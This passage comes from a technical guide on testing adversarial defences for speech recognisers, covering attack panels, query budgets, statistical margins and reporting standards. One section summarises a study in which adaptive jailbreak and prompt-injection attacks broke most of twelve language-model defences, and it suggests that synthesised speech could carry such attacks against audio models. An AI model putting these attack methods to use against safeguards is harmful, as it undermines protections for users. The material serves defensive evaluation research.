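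A defence that adds noise, compresses the sound or tries to remove perturbations should be tested with a waveform attack whose optimisation includes the defence. Chen, Song and colleagues tested their attack against compression and against added noise, and it still succeeded on more than 20% of requests within ten tries. They applied these defences to perturbations they had already computed, so an attack adapted to the defences might well do better. Wording attacks are a poor test of whether such a defence removes perturbations, because a defence that preserves clear speech also preserves the words. They are still worth running if the defence's designers claim it stops jailbreaks in general.

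## How many attacks and recordings does a credible claim need?

None of the attacks compared so far was the strongest against every system and defence, so testers usually run several. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each recording across all the attacks before averaging. For example, if two attacks break 30 and 25 of 100 recordings, with 10 in common, together they break 45. Robust accuracy is then at most 55%, compared with the 70% suggested by the stronger attack alone.

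Each attack missed most of the recordings that the other broke, so a third might well break some that both missed.

The same rule applies to word error rates. Suppose two recordings have ten words each. Attack A causes error rates of 80% on the first and 20% on the second, while attack B causes 30% and 60%. Attack A averages 50% and attack B averages 45%, but taking the worst result for each recording, 80% and 60%, gives an average of 70%.

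All the attacks must stay within the same perturbation budget, or the loudest will seem strongest. If the defence is randomised, the tester should average each attack's result over several runs before picking the worst result for the defence. Otherwise, one unlucky draw of the defence's noise counts as a weakness, which is fair only if the threat model lets the attacker try repeatedly.

### AutoAttack and panels with a query limit

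*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for testing image classifiers. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune.

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss starts with large steps. Whenever progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation so far.
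- Auto-PGD with a second loss aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again aiming at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The second loss is useful because a very confident classifier can make the ordinary gradient vanish. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two classes score 8 and 2. The second loss compares the gap between the first two scores with the gap between the first and third:

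−(10 − 8) / (10 − 2) = −0.25.

If the classifier multiplied all its scores by 100, it would make the same decisions and this loss would still be −0.25. But the probability of the correct class would round to exactly 1, which would make the gradient of the ordinary loss zero.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two image defences that Croce and Hein tested.

| Attack | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
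|---|---|---|
| none | 79.28 | 93.52 |
| Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | 39.99 | 89.48 |
| Auto-PGD, second loss | 32.34 | 0.00 |
| FAB | 79.28 | 0.00 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 | 35.82 |
| worst result for each image | 18.50 | 0.00 |
| *robust accuracy first reported* | 52.4 | 31.4 |

FAB never succeeded against the first defence, and Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss hardly affected the second. A tester who used only one attack could have badly misjudged either defence.

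For all but one of 49 image models without randomness, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It isn't adapted to any particular defence, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack.

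Adding attacks to a panel brings diminishing returns. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) proves that an attack never adds more successes to a panel than it would to a smaller version of that panel. The paper's method, AutoAE, repeatedly adds the attack that gains the most successes per extra step. On the defence used to build it, the resulting panel is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same candidate attacks and number of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks left off the candidate list.

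*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to build panels for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Its attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class. One run therefore shows how many images withstand the attack at every perturbation size, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each size.

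They built the panels on 17 image defences and tested them on 13 others. When the budget limited how much any pixel could change, the 12,000-query panel matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13 across the whole range of budgets. At the budget AutoAttack normally uses, the panel matched or beat it on only five, though the average difference was just 0.2 points.

Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered the measured accuracy of the 13 defences by at most 0.6 points. About half of the extra queries went to repeating attacks from new random starting points, and most of the rest to one additional algorithm. However, every attack in these panels uses gradients, so when a defence masks its gradients, the panels could miss the same weaknesses that PGD misses. The small gain from extra queries is therefore no reason to stop at 4,000 on an unfamiliar audio defence.

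The smallest panel can save work when a tester compares a new defence with an old one. If the new defence scores lower after 4,000 queries than the old one did after 12,000, the tester can reject it, because more queries can only lower its score. This doesn't prove that the old defence is stronger, since a better attack might lower the old defence's score too.

### What hinders a standard panel for speech

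Command classifiers and speaker-identification systems score each class, so AutoAttack should work on them with few changes. Speaker verification has only two outcomes, accept and reject, so it lacks the third score that AutoAttack's second loss needs.

Because speech recognisers output sequences, Nafez and colleagues had to drop FAB and the second loss. They adapted Square Attack to change patches of a spectrogram and combined it with ordinary Auto-PGD. In all six of their comparisons, this pair raised the word error rate by 0.3 to 4 points less than a single PGD attack with momentum and an adjustable step size. These were transfer attacks, so the results don't show how the pair would perform with full access to a defended recogniser.

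Targeted attacks are also difficult to standardise. An image classifier has a fixed list of wrong classes to aim at, but a speech recogniser can output any sentence, and some sentences are much easier to force than others. A standard panel would need an agreed list of target sentences, matched to the length of each recording.

Researchers also disagree about noise budgets. Most image defences in Croce and Hein's tests used one of a few standard limits. Audio papers use signal-to-noise ratios, limits on each sample or masking thresholds, set at many different levels. Testers could report the share of recordings that survive at every noise level, as Scionis and colleagues do for images, but they would still have to agree on a measure of noise.

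AutoAttack has partial equivalents for speech. Olivier and Raj released the code for their 2022 comparison as an extensible package of attacks. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) tests recognisers on accents, noise and other disturbances, and on two kinds of adversarial attack, one computed for each recording and one that works across recordings. It averages over perturbations and levels of severity, so it measures typical damage rather than the worst result for each recording. Armory, a software platform for testing defences, provides baseline results for several attacks on the recogniser DeepSpeech 2.

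### How much do more steps matter?

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* includes the psychoacoustic attack of Qin and colleagues, which first looks for a perturbation that makes the recogniser output the target sentence, then makes that perturbation harder to hear. The word error rate was 63% with 100 steps in the first stage, 20% with 200 and 11% with 400. These rates are evidently measured against the target sentence, so a lower rate means a stronger attack. A tester who stopped at 100 steps would have thought the recogniser fairly resistant.

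The baselines also suggest that targeted attacks can cause more transcription errors than untargeted ones. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, untargeted PGD raised the word error rate against the true transcript from 10% to 46%, while PGD with a random target sentence raised it from 11% to 103%. Differences in settings may explain part of this, since Armory doesn't list the number of steps for these runs. But Croce and Hein found something similar with images, where aiming Auto-PGD at specific wrong classes was more effective than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on three of their four datasets. A test of an untargeted claim should therefore include some targeted attacks, scored by whether they cause any error.

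A later Armory test used target sentences that change only a few key words, such as replacing "good" with "bad". An attack can then reverse the meaning with only a low word error rate, so the test measured how many transcripts contradicted the original sentence. After 500 steps of PGD at 30 dB, 95% of transcripts contradicted it without a defence and 79% with one.

Armory has no result for the psychoacoustic attack on the defended recogniser, because the attack and the defence don't work together in the software. A result missing for this reason is not evidence that the defence works.

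### What can 100 recordings show?

Even with a perfect attack, the result depends on which recordings the tester happened to choose. If a share p of n randomly chosen recordings survives, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n).

If a model gets 84% of 100 recordings right under attack, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the attack would probably leave between 77% and 91% correct on a much larger set. With 320 recordings, the margin is 4 points, and with 1,000 it is 2.3. Halving the margin takes four times as many recordings. If an attack fails on all 100, its success rate on similar recordings could still be about 3%.

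The margin of error for a word error rate should come from repeatedly resampling whole recordings. One perturbation often garbles a whole sentence, so the tester cannot treat each word as a separate trial.

Testers should compare two defences on the same recordings. Suppose one defence protects 84 of 100 recordings and the other protects 78. If the first protects the same 78 and six more, the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03). If instead 16 recordings survive only with the first defence and 10 only with the second, the difference is still six but could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Readers can't tell which case occurred if a paper gives only the two percentages.

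The margin of error doesn't account for a weak attack. If a better attack would reduce 84% to 40%, testing more recordings with the weak one would narrow the margin around 84% without bringing the estimate closer to 40%.

With limited computing time, a tester may therefore need to choose between more recordings and more steps. Armory ran 100 first-stage steps on 320 recordings, or 32,000 steps in total. The same total would allow 400 steps on 80 recordings. For a success rate near 50%, the smaller sample would double the margin of error from about 5.5 to 11 points. But going from 100 to 400 steps changed the word error rate by 52 points, so the extra steps are worth more here.

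A tester can find out how many steps an attack needs by trying it on perhaps 30 recordings and doubling the number of steps until the result barely changes, a check that Carlini and colleagues also recommend. After that, remaining computing time is better used to test more recordings. The tester should pick the recordings at random before seeing any results, since a set chosen for being easy or hard to attack doesn't represent the rest.

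Running a whole panel of attacks can take a very long time. AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps on an image that survives its attacks, not counting Square Attack. In 2022, 200 steps of PGD on the medium Whisper model took about two minutes per sentence. At that speed, 1,900 steps would take about 19 minutes per recording, or about 32 hours for 100 recordings. If the defence is random and each step averages the gradient over 20 draws, the same test would take about 26 days.

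If each attack is scored only as a success or failure on each recording, the tester can save computation by running the fastest attack first and trying the others only on recordings where the earlier ones failed. AutoAttack works this way, so in tests by Scionis and colleagues its average ranged from about 200 queries per image on very weak defences to about 7,000 on strong ones. This doesn't work for average word error rates, because a later attack may garble a transcript more than the first successful one did.

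Another way is to test a smaller model. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) used 100 sentences and the smallest version of Whisper, partly so that its search could try more candidates in the time available. A smaller model is reasonable for comparing attacks, but its error rates don't carry over to larger models. In 2022, PGD did far more damage to the smallest Whisper models than to the largest.

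### The study of twelve language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences of text language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. The original papers had mostly tested them with fixed collections of attack texts or general search methods that took no account of the defence.

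The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient-based attacks, attacks written by a language model trained with rewards for success, a genetic search in which a language model proposes the changes, and attacks devised by people in an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power and checked the successes by hand.

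The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. As little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against two defences that try to keep the model focused on its user's request, but the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

The study tested no audio, but it is most relevant to audio language models, because an attacker can use the same kind of search to find wording and then have a speech synthesiser read it out. *AEGIS*, for example, has so far shown low rates of unsafe answers only on fixed collections of recordings. The results are less relevant to codecs, purifiers and other defences that alter the waveform, where gradient attacks may work better. Nasr and colleagues found gradients unreliable for choosing words, but a waveform can be changed by tiny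 amounts. They also chose which defences to test, so their results don't give the probability that a new audio defence will fail.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in a day. By this standard, a tester's limited computing time weakens the test, because an attacker may have more. A limit on queries to a closed service is an exception, because it applies to the attacker too.

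### Matching the claim to the evidence

A defence can look strong or weak depending on what the attacker is allowed to use. Nafez and colleagues ran the same 50-step attack at the same noise limit on a Polish version of Whisper protected by their defence, TransferBreaker.

| Model used to compute the attack | Word error rate of the defended model |
|---|---|
| none (clean recordings) | 12.0% |
| the public model | 24.2% |
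| a substitute trained with the same defence on other data | 44.1% |
| the defended model itself | 57.5% |

Each row supports a different claim. TransferBreaker gives good protection against someone who has only the public model, and much less against someone who has stolen the private one. Nafez and colleagues designed it for attackers without access to the private model, so the last row doesn't refute their claim, but it shows users what would happen if the model leaked.

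Whatever the claim, a paper should give the threat model, the system's performance on clean recordings, the number of recordings with a margin of error, and the settings of every attack. It should also release the result for each recording, so that others can add their own attacks to the panel. Carlini and colleagues ask for the code and the trained model as well. In one re-test of image defences they mention, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

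The other details depend on which of three claims the paper makes.

- "It resists these fixed attacks" is the right claim when the attacks took no account of the defence. The paper should name the attacks or recordings, the model used to make them, and their success rate without the defence. It should also say whether the defence was trained on similar attacks.
- "It resists the adaptive attacks we tried" requires attacks on the whole defended system. The paper should explain how the attacks dealt with each part of the defence, and give the numbers of steps, restarts and random draws. It should show what happened when the researchers doubled the steps and raised the budget, along with other checks for a failed attack. For a detector, it should report the false-alarm rate as well.
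- "It is certified" requires a proof. The paper should give the size and type of perturbation covered, the share of recordings both correct and certified, the number of noisy copies, and the chance of error. If the deployed version differs from the certified one, it needs its own adaptive test.

The first claim covers only attackers who don't adapt to the defence. Testing with attacks can support the second claim but not the third, however many attacks are used. The certified share of a random sample only estimates the share for new recordings, with the usual margin of error for a sampled percentage. A service can also compute a certificate for each new recording, but this shows only that small perturbations wouldn't change the output, which may still be wrong.
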